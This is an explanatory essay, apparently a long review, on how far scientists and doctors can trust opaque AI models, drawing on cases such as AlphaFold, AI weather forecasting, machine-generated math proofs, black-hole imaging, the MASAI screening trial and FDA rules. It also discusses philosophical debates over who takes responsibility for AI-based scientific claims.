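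AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a protein a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the prediction would agree with a measured structure. Researchers calculate the actual agreement by taking the distances between an amino acid and its neighbours in the measured structure and counting how many the prediction reproduces, within tolerances from 0.5 to 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). AlphaFold learned to estimate this figure during training, when the measured structures were available. DeepMind treats a score above 90 as very high confidence and one below 50 as very low. Because the score is based on an amino acid's near neighbours, two halves of a protein can both score above 90 even if AlphaFold has the angle between them wrong. A different score estimates that kind of error.

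The confidence score also comes from an opaque network, so users need evidence that high scores indicate accurate predictions. The crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared predictions with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but about 10% of the amino acids with scores above 90 were more than two ångströms out of place. That is longer than a typical chemical bond and enough to mislead someone designing a drug to fit the protein. If ten amino acids with such scores line the pocket where the drug should bind, and their errors are independent, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but a very confident prediction can still be wrong in the binding pocket.

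Terwilliger's group recommends treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment. That advice puts AlphaFold in the context of discovery, where Mizrahi thinks it belongs. But many uses need less certainty. A biologist who wants to know roughly which part of a protein faces outwards can reasonably rely on a high score, since errors of a few ångströms would seldom change the answer. AlphaFold's record can justify rough claims like this even if it is too weak to justify precise ones.

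A correct shape also doesn't answer every question about a protein. Chen and colleagues, whom Mizrahi quotes, note that AlphaFold learned from finished structures and skips the folding process. They compare this to fast-forwarding a film to the final scene. A biologist may be justified in citing AlphaFold for a protein's shape, but its prediction doesn't support a claim about how the protein folded into that shape.

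### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model daily alongside its conventional model, which uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move. The AI model learned from decades of past weather and doesn't solve those equations. No forecaster can trace how it turns today's weather into a forecast for next week.

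Weather forecasters can compare every AI forecast with the temperatures, winds and pressures that instruments later record. A global forecast yields thousands of these comparisons each day, while an antibiotic search may yield a few hundred test results. The comparisons are also easier to interpret than those in a hospital, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather, whereas a doctor who acts on a prediction may prevent the outcome it predicted. Since the checking is continuous, forecasters will notice if the model becomes less accurate as the climate changes.

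On most days this is about as good a justification as a record of success can give, but it is weaker for rare events. Even a model with ten years of daily scores has been tested on very few once-in-fifty-years storms, so its good average is little evidence of how well it forecasts them. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European Centre's conventional model did better than all of them, and the AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. Governments use such forecasts to decide whether to evacuate a town. A forecaster who runs both kinds of model can see when they disagree, and has some reason to prefer the conventional one, which is based on physics, when the weather is unlike anything in the training data.

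### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a stricter check than any experiment. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can test whether each step follows from the ones before it. If the proof passes, its validity doesn't depend on whether a person or an unexplained neural network wrote it.

OpenAI tested this arrangement on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 42% of the main results came with Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos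 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. One had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November it had corrected further papers whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Because experts had not checked every paper, three withdrawals out of 722 do not show that the error rate was low.

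The unformalized manuscripts have an advantage over a bare prediction because they contain written proofs, which a mathematician can read without understanding the model. But the reading is slow and sometimes fails. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

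The model's record can't yet justify belief in a proof that nobody has checked, because its failures haven't been published. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and a mathematician might sensibly rely on one when choosing a research topic. But Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Readers would also need to know how often the model had produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong. Until they have that information, an unformalized result is best treated as a conjecture with a detailed supporting argument.

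Even when a proof passes Lean, a person must check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose a paper announces a result about all objects of a certain kind, but a mistake in the formal definition means that no such objects exist. Any statement about all of them is then trivially true, and Lean will accept the proof. Checking the definitions and the final statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, and requires no knowledge of the network.

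These proofs don't fit Duede's division of labour neatly. In the knot example, the network gave a hint and people supplied the proof, but OpenAI's model supplied both the claim and its justification. The formalized results still meet the demand behind Mizrahi's rule, because people can inspect every step that supports the theorem. The justification may come from a black box as long as people can check it.

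### Black-hole images and the missing true answer

Astronomers can often check an opaque model's results by looking at the pictures themselves. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble space telescope. Volunteers first marked 1,488 trails by eye. A model trained on their work then flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the model recognized a trail, because an expert could look at the picture and reject the mistakes.

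The Event Horizon Telescope makes images of black holes by combining radio dishes around the world into an array that resolves detail as finely as a single dish the size of the Earth would. But the dishes collect only scattered samples of the signal, and many very different images fit the same samples. An imaging program has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is smooth or that the source is compact. Scientists can't check the result against a known picture of the black hole, because no better telescope exists to take one.

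The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration released its first image, of the black hole M87\*, in 2019, and one of Sagittarius A\*, at the centre of our galaxy, in 2022. It made both with conventional imaging programs and relied on agreement between the programs' results. Most of the images produced by several methods, with many different settings, showed a ring, so the astronomers trust the ring. The bright spots on it moved from one method to another, so the astronomers treat them as by-products of the processing.

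Machine learning could do this work much faster, and the astronomers need the speed. The collaboration published its image from the 2018 observations only in 2024, and results from the 2021 observations in 2025. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers may use an opaque method if they train it on a wide range of physically reasonable cases, keep track of the biases their choices introduce, and test it first where other methods have already given answers. They consider this enough for monitoring the two black holes already imaged, at the same resolution. For anything new, they also require the results to agree with those of independent methods.

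A model can fail on cases that differ from those it was trained on. One cosmology model could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from the properties of a single galaxy, but it failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program. It had presumably learned some peculiarity of the program used to train it, though nobody could easily identify the peculiarity because the network was opaque.

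All the simulations may differ from the real universe in the same way. Researchers have applied PRIMO, a machine-learning method trained on 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, to the M87\* data, producing an image about twice as sharp as the original. The extra sharpness comes from the simulations, in which certain coarse patterns occur with certain fine ones. PRIMO's developers have some evidence that it doesn't simply reproduce its training data. It recovered simulated black holes with a spin that wasn't in its training set, and a version trained on random blobs could still reconstruct black-hole images, though less efficiently.

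Doboszewski and Elder nonetheless consider the finest details unreliable, because no other method can confirm them. PRIMO's training also used a black hole mass taken partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations, so its agreement with the 2019 image is weaker evidence than it seems. Sagittarius A\* would be an even harder case. The collaboration checked its simulations of that black hole against 11 observed properties, and none matched them all. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. Nobody knows whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements is to blame. A network trained on these simulations would inherit any errors in them, and making the network readable would not remove those errors.

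Methods can agree because they share a mistake. If three methods each produce a false feature 10% of the time, independently, all three will go wrong together in one case in a thousand. If the error comes from a shared assumption or a fault in the data they all use, they may go wrong together in as many as one case in ten. Different authors and different code don't guarantee independence, and independence is harder to establish for an opaque method because nobody can list everything it assumes.

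Agreement with other methods also confirms only what those methods can detect. A fast opaque method that reproduces the ring saves astronomers time, but if it alone shows a finer structure inside the ring, they have nothing to compare that structure with. They can still publish it as a prediction. Astronomers have proposed a larger array and a radio telescope in orbit, either of which could resolve finer detail than the present dishes and show whether PRIMO's sharper ring is real.

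## Who answers for a scientific claim that rests on an opaque model?

If a claim in a scientific paper turns out to be wrong, other researchers expect the authors to find out why. The authors can usually go back to a measurement, a sample or a line of code. If the claim came from an opaque model, they may be able to show only that the model had done well in earlier tests. Philosophers disagree about whether authors in that position can vouch for the claim, although journals already require them to.

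### Trust between scientists

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues that nobody can properly vouch for such a claim. Social epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have to depend on work that they cannot check themselves.
2. They may do so only if they can trust somebody who takes responsibility for that work.
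3. An AI system cannot take responsibility, so a person must take it for the system.
4. A person can take full responsibility for a tool only by understanding how it works.
5. Nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque model works.

It follows that nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque model, and that scientists who depend on one have nobody to trust.

The argument starts from the division of labour. A study may need a geneticist, a statistician and a radiologist, none of whom could check the others' work, so each has to trust the others. Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in treating trust as more than reliance, because only trust can be betrayed. A statistician may be disappointed when her computer breaks, but she has no reason to feel wronged, as she would if a colleague had invented data. Peer review, training and good records reduce the need for trust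 but don't remove it, because somebody has to trust the reviewers and the people who keep the records.

Scientists also trust each other's value judgements. A researcher who sorts borderline tissue samples into cancerous and healthy must decide whether it is worse to miss a cancer or to call healthy tissue cancerous, and her colleagues have to accept that decision without seeing her make it each time.

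On Koskinen's account, ordinary instruments cause no difficulty because people can answer for them. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers rather than the bridge itself, and a biologist who can't explain how her microscope works can trust its designers, who can explain it. Even the developers of an opaque model can't explain how it works, so nobody can answer for the value judgements that its classifications may involve.

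Koskinen considers two solutions. The first is computational reliabilism. She thinks it describes what scientists do well but leaves out who is responsible. The second is to treat the scientist and the model as a single agent and hold the scientist responsible for both, but then the scientist would have to notice when the model goes wrong. Koskinen describes a printed patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labeled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a less absurd mistake.

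She concludes only that the accepted account of why science deserves trust doesn't cover opaque models, not that scientists should give them up. She agrees with Duede that scientists may freely use a model to find ideas, as with halicin, if they justify those ideas in some other way.

### What taking responsibility requires

The philosopher Uwe Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science needs trust between people. He points out that much AI-based science uses models that people can follow, such as regressions and decision trees. This point narrows Koskinen's conclusion but doesn't help a biologist who needs AlphaFold, because people can't follow how that model reaches its results.

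Peters mainly objects to the premise that a person must understand a tool to take responsibility for it, and the dispute depends on that premise. He thinks it is enough if people can design, monitor and control the tool so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do this without knowing what each weight in a network contributes.

He compares developers to the parents of a three-year-old, who must answer for the damage their child does even though they don't fully understand why the child did it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who vouches for a result tells other people that they may believe it. Few parents would do that for everything their child says, even if they would pay for a window the child broke. Koskinen draws a similar distinction in a 2024 rejoinder, which Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She holds developers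 morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility". Peters objects that this lets developers deny that they are answerable for a model's accuracy by citing opacity they chose to build in.

Peters has a better argument. No researcher knows everything that influenced her own judgement, so if people could vouch only for processes they fully understood, scientists couldn't vouch for their own conclusions. Koskinen replies that scientists have to give public reasons that others can examine, not report what happened in their heads. For instance, if a study depends on sorting images into classes, she thinks somebody must be able to explain, if asked, the criteria for individual decisions.

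Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She supports her diagnosis by pointing to protein deposits called amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. Peters thinks that an opaque model with a post hoc explanation can, in principle, offer similar reasons. The explanation can highlight part of the scan, and the developers can report the model's training and accuracy. The developers can also hide the highlighted part to see whether the model performs worse, or check whether several explanation methods pick out the same features. He admits that current methods may still need a lot of improvement. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research with opaque models might deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

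The example also partly supports Koskinen. When the radiologist points to plaques, a colleague can look for them, and medical research connects plaques with the disease. If a model highlights the same plaques, the colleague can make the same check without relying on the model. But if the model highlights an area where no radiologist sees anything unusual, hiding that area may show that the prediction depends on it, but not that it is a sign of Alzheimer's disease. The only reasons left to trust the prediction are then the model's training and its record.

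Duede argues in a separate paper that scientists cannot trust deep learning for the same reasons they trust instruments or experts. The maker of a thermometer can explain from physics why the liquid rises, and a colleague can answer questions and has a reputation to lose. A network has neither advantage, even if it has a long record of success, so a scientist who relies on it needs a different reason to trust it.

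*Of opaque oracles*, another reply to Koskinen, uses the example of AlphaFold to argue that scientists need good evidence that a model is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. On this view, scientists still have to trust people, but they trust those who tested the network instead of someone who understands it.

This seems the most workable answer, because testers can give the public reasons that Koskinen asks for. A crystallographer who has compared AlphaFold's predictions with measured structures can say how she chose the proteins and what she counted as an error. But she can vouch only for the kinds of protein she tested. If someone applies the model to a very different kind, nobody can vouch for the result, and Koskinen's objection applies again. The tests also can't settle which errors matter most, so the scientists who use the model must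 make and defend that value judgement themselves.

### What journals ask of authors

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January 2026, the committee added a section on AI in publishing, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE, 2026). According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the committee does not allow AI tools to be listed as authors because AI cannot take responsibility for the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat journal PJOHNS, bars AI authorship for the same reason. It also tells authors to review and edit AI-written text carefully, because such text can sound authoritative and still be wrong.

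The reasoning is similar outside medicine. Springer, whose parent company publishes *Nature*, holds that authors are accountable for their work and that this accountability "cannot be effectively applied to LLMs" (large language models). The table *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes this rule and Springer's requirement that authors document their use of LLMs, normally in the methods section. *Science* and *JAMA* also ruled out AI authors in 2023.

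These editors and publishers agree with Koskinen that only people can take responsibility, but they don't require the understanding that she thinks responsibility involves. Under the ICMJE's long-standing criteria, each author agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy. This requirement is closer to Peters's view, since authors can promise to investigate a model's errors without claiming to know how it works. They can rerun the model, test it on new cases and withdraw the paper if the model fails. But they may never learn why it failed, which would make it hard to tell which of its other results are also wrong.

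The ICMJE's 2026 update also asks that all authors be able to review the data behind a study's results, which matters more for opaque models than the wording suggests. If academics work with authors from outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so. Enago describes this as a response to worries about sponsors who control the data.

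Suppose university doctors and a company publish a study in which the company's secret model sorted 20,000 scans. If the scans are part of the primary data, at least one of the doctors should have had access to them. The data rule doesn't entitle the doctors to the model's weights, which they couldn't interpret anyway. But they could have radiologists read 500 of the scans without seeing the model's answers, and then report how often the radiologists and the model agreed. The doctors could vouch for that comparison themselves.

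### Prediction without understanding

Authors who can vouch for a model's predictions may still be unable to say what those predictions reveal about the world. Scientists who know how a drug kills bacteria can work out how the bacteria might become resistant and design a better drug. A model that only predicts which molecules will work is much less help with either task.

Looking inside the model may not provide that knowledge. Sullivan thinks understanding depends mainly on the evidence that links a model to the phenomenon, and compares a network that classifies skin lesions with one meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with cancer, so the first network can add to their understanding. No comparable evidence connects faces with sexual orientation. Even someone who could follow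 every step of the second network might not know whether it had detected something about biology or about how people present themselves in photographs.

Gianmarco Mengaldo, an engineer, is more hopeful about looking inside opaque models. He argues that scientists should extract the principles a successful model uses and compare them with their own ideas. If the two differ, they have something new to investigate. The mathematicians who studied knots did something similar when they measured which inputs their network relied on.

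Researchers check whether a model is reliable by comparing its outputs with the outcomes of the phenomenon, and whether an explanation of the model is faithful by comparing it with the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue on conceptual, not experimental, grounds that neither comparison tests whether the model produces its outputs in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes. More accurate predictions or a more faithful explanation would not settle that question either.

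The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is an example. Its explanation described the model exactly, but anyone who took that explanation as an account of the disease would have been wrong, even if the model had correctly predicted every death in the records.

Oh and Jin still allow scientists to treat such explanations as hypotheses if they can compare them with established theory, experiments, or evidence from similar systems whose workings they know. This is compatible with Mengaldo's proposal, because he wants explanations to start investigations. The chemists who extracted molecular fragments from their antibiotic networks used the fragments this way.

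*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* makes a more optimistic case for what success can prove. Many philosophers believe that successful scientific theories must be approximately true because their predictions would otherwise be a miracle. The paper argues that if this reasoning is sound, a version of it also applies to systems such as AlphaFold, whose success would then suggest that they accurately represent critical aspects of the world.

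Successful prediction is weaker evidence that a model has the right structure when many models succeed for other reasons, just as a medical alarm is weaker evidence of a disease when the disease is rare. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 models in some field have the right structure, meaning that they work as the phenomenon does. If 90% of those 100 predict well, and so do 20% of the other 900, then 270 models predict well, but only 90 of them, or one in three, have the right structure.

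The kind of success also matters. If the pneumonia model had predicted deaths correctly in a hospital that gave asthmatic patients no special treatment, that would have been much better evidence about asthma than its success on the original records. Generative models produce new data, such as a protein structure or a weather forecast. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) similarly thinks scientists should assess these models against the phenomenon instead of the data.

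*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that scientists who trust AI tools may believe they understand more than they do, and that technical improvements alone probably won't remove this risk. Even a faithful explanation of a model could add to the risk, because scientists can easily mistake it for an explanation of the phenomenon being studied.

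## How much testing justifies using an opaque tool on patients?

Doctors often have to treat patients before anyone understands the disease or the treatment. If they may prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, perhaps they may also use an opaque model, as long as somebody has tested it well enough. This comparison is one of the main arguments for opaque tools in medicine, and it also suggests how they should be tested.

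### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

London based his charge of "lethal prejudice" on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks the evidence that both drugs helped patients mattered more than an explanation.

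He also points out that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were mistaken. Researchers also once gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died more often than the others. A doctor could have given patients a clear and plausible reason for either treatment.

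London contrasts medicine with bridge building. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant physics, but medical knowledge is patchy. Doctors' judgement is also partly opaque. Patients seldom match the people in clinical trials, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses in ways that neither they nor their colleagues can fully explain.

He wants demanding tests instead. Developers should state exactly which decision a tool supports, as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and discourage other uses. They should test the tool on data from varied settings and look for the circumstances in which it fails. They should then compare it with ordinary care in a prospective trial that follows patients forward in time and measures outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals should keep checking the tool after that.

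London applies this standard to the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. In his view, using it to decide whom to admit would have been the mistake, because nobody had tested it for that decision. This is a fair reading, but even if a trial of admission decisions had exposed the problem, as the readable rule did, it would have done so only after some asthmatic patients had gone home without intensive care.

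### Reliability as a reason for belief

Computational reliabilism offers a philosophical basis for London's practical argument. This view treats a process's record of success as a reason to believe its results. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and in 2021 Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI.

Developers and experts can assess a model's reliability in several ways. Developers can check that the program carries out the intended calculation and that its results match real-world observations. They can vary the inputs or settings to see whether the results stay much the same, and look at how well similar methods have worked. Experts can also judge whether the design and the results make sense. For a network that reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast), a hospital might ask how accurate it was on scans from other hospitals, whether small changes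 in brightness alter its answers, and what radiologists thought of its mistakes.

Durán and Jongsma think reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's decision, so doctors still have to deliberate about how to act on a reliable result. For example, a model may correctly predict that an operation would add three months to a patient's life, but the patient may not want to spend those months recovering from surgery.

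The theory also sets no minimum for how reliable a tool must be. A model that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for choosing which scans a radiologist reads first, but not for sending people home without further tests. The minimum depends on how much harm an error would do and how well doctors manage without the tool.

### How far software resembles a drug

Aspirin has the same active ingredient in every hospital, and will have the same one next year. Patients differ, but a drug trial in one country is usually good evidence about the same drug in another. How well software performs also depends on the local scanners, how staff record their findings and the alarm threshold. The second Epic sepsis model, for instance, needed very different thresholds at different health systems. A label can restrict a tool to one purpose, as London suggests, but it can't list every local difference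 that might affect the result.

The maker may also change the software after the tests. A drug company that altered a molecule would have a new drug and would have to start testing again. Software companies routinely release new versions, and a small change may improve the average result while making the tool worse for some patients.

Drugs and software also reach the market on different evidence. Regulators normally require a drug company to try a new drug on patients before selling it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often obtain clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for AI software the evidence often consists of tests on past records. Those tests can show how often a model agrees with the recorded diagnosis, but not what doctors would have done with its advice or whether patients would have been better off.

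Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers later recalled some, often within a year of clearance. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never gone through clinical testing. This doesn't prove that clinical testing would have caught the faults, because untested devices may differ from tested ones in other ways.

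Drug development also gives reason to distrust promising early results. According to figures London cites, about nine in ten drugs that look good enough to enter clinical development never win approval, and half of those that do well enough to reach the last stage of trials fail there. If AI tools are similar, many that do well on past records will not help patients.

In other ways software is easier to test than a drug. A hospital can run a model on 50,000 old scans without putting any patient at risk. It can also compare the old and new versions of a model on the same scans, and London notes that a program is easier to measure and improve than an expert's judgement. The drug analogy therefore supports testing tools on patients before relying on them, but it gives little reason to assume that one successful trial will still apply after the software or the hospital has changed.

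### What a run of correct answers proves

Suppose that a company tests a diagnostic tool on 300 patients and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the tool errs at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper limit the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

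Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n. For 300 error-free cases, the limit is 1%. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, a company needs 3,000 error-free cases. One mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The 95% confidence in such a claim means that the method gives a correct limit about 95% of the time. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If 100 companies each tested such a tool on 300 cases, about five could advertise a perfect record. A hospital that saw only those five results would overestimate the tools, so it should ask how many tests a company ran and whether it published them all.

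The calculation assumes that someone knows the right answer in every case, that the test patients resemble future patients, and that the tool stays the same. It also assumes that errors occur independently. Three hundred scans from one machine share that machine's peculiarities, so they provide almost no evidence about how the tool will perform on scans from another make.

The number of cases that can reveal a particular kind of error may be much smaller than the total. If 1% of the 300 patients have the disease, only three are ill, and by the same reasoning a tool that detects all three could still miss up to 63% of ill people. To show that a tool misses no more than 1% of cancers, its maker would need to test it on 300 patients with cancer and have no misses. If six in every 1,000 people screened had cancer, that would mean screening about 50,000 people. Similarly, if only ten of the 300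 patients belonged to a minority group, a tool that made no errors on those ten could still be wrong for up to about 26% of the group.

A hospital also needs to know how the tool compares with its doctors. A 1% error rate would be better than that of doctors who are wrong 3% of the time, but worse than that of doctors who are wrong 0.5% of the time. The best way to find out is to assign patients at random to care with or without the tool.

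### A randomized trial in breast cancer screening

Researchers in Sweden tested an AI system for breast cancer screening in the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

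The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these at the screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. Researchers count them to check whether a new method overlooks dangerous tumours. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after earlier reports on detection and workload.

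| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers aimed to show that the AI system would not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its target because the upper limit of the interval is below 1.20, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI *reduces* interval cancers. The interval is wide because even this large trial had only 175 interval cancers.

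The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the others at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up could help separate these possibilities. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

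MASAI comes close to what London asks for. The researchers tested the tool in one defined use, compared it with ordinary care and followed the women for about two years, and nobody had to explain individual risk scores. A screening programme like Sweden's would have good grounds for using the same system in the same way. The evidence is weaker for other programmes, because the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial also can't show how the system would perform without radiologists.

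### When US law asks for tests instead of reasons

Few AI tools go through a trial like MASAI, and how much evidence a maker must produce before selling one depends partly on the law. In 2016 the US Congress excluded some medical software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion for software that helps clinicians make decisions. Such software must meet all four of these criteria:

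1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

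A program that calculates CURB-65 and displays the findings behind the score would probably meet all four. An opaque model that estimated the risk of death from the same patient's record, with no explanation, would probably fail the last. The chest-scan network of Chao and colleagues would fail the first because it reads images, even if somebody found a way to explain its results.

Software that fails any of the criteria can count as a device. Its maker must then show the FDA that it is safe and effective, unless the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for that kind of product. US law therefore allows opaque tools, but a maker that can't show clinicians the basis of a recommendation usually has to give the FDA evidence that the tool works.

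However, knowing a tool's reasons is different from having evidence that it works. A doctor can review every step of a simple score without learning that it performs badly on patients like hers. If the score falls outside the definition of a device, its maker may never have to show the FDA any test results. Language models make the fourth criterion harder to apply, because a doctor may be able to check the reasons a model writes even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer.

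### Assessing generative AI like a doctor

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, such as the models behind chatbots. Some developers are working towards authorization. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that draft reports on chest X-rays for radiologists to review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That status can speed up a review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

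In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not settle whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

Testers could usually run older software on a representative sample of the inputs it would receive. A patient can type almost anything into a chatbot, and the same question may get different answers on different days. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency therefore thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this kind of testing. It is hard to hold a chatbot to London's rule that a tool should do only what somebody has tested it for.

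The FDA first proposes to rank a device's risk in two ways. One ranking is by the device's level of activity. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision and acting autonomously. The other ranking is by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A program that told a patient her average blood sugar would rank low on both, while one that changed her insulin dose without supervision would rank high on both.

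The agency then suggests a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on the way doctors qualify. Medical boards don't test a doctor on every case she might meet. They examine her knowledge and reasoning, and she also practises under supervision. The health policy specialists Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal had already proposed overseeing clinical generative AI in a similar way, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*. The version in the discussion paper has two stages, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes:

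- In *benchmarking*, testers use standard questions and cases to assess the device's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to handle new situations.
- In *clinical confirmation*, they collect evidence that it works in real or realistic conditions. They might run it on past patients' data, have it talk to people playing patients or ask clinicians to judge its answers. For some devices they would need a randomized trial.

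Another option is *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. This protects patients during the test, but it can't show how clinicians would respond to the device's advice. Whatever the method, the FDA wants to assess the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness that the drug analogy doesn't share. Medical exams are useful partly because a person who can answer difficult questions about heart failure will almost certainly also notice when a patient has misunderstood the word "daily". Nobody can assume that a model's abilities go together in this way. It may do well on an exam because similar questions appeared in its training data, then fail when a patient describes the same problem in unusual words. A fault in a model can also affect every hospital that uses it, whereas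 a weak doctor harms only her own patients. A model that does well on a benchmark is therefore worth testing clinically, but its score is a poor substitute for that testing.

### Objections to the FDA's ideas

The discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One set came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber objects to broad claims of "competency". It would prefer the FDA to test how well a device performs specific clinical tasks, such as gathering information from patients or recognizing when they need urgent care. Testers would report where the device was and wasn't reliable.

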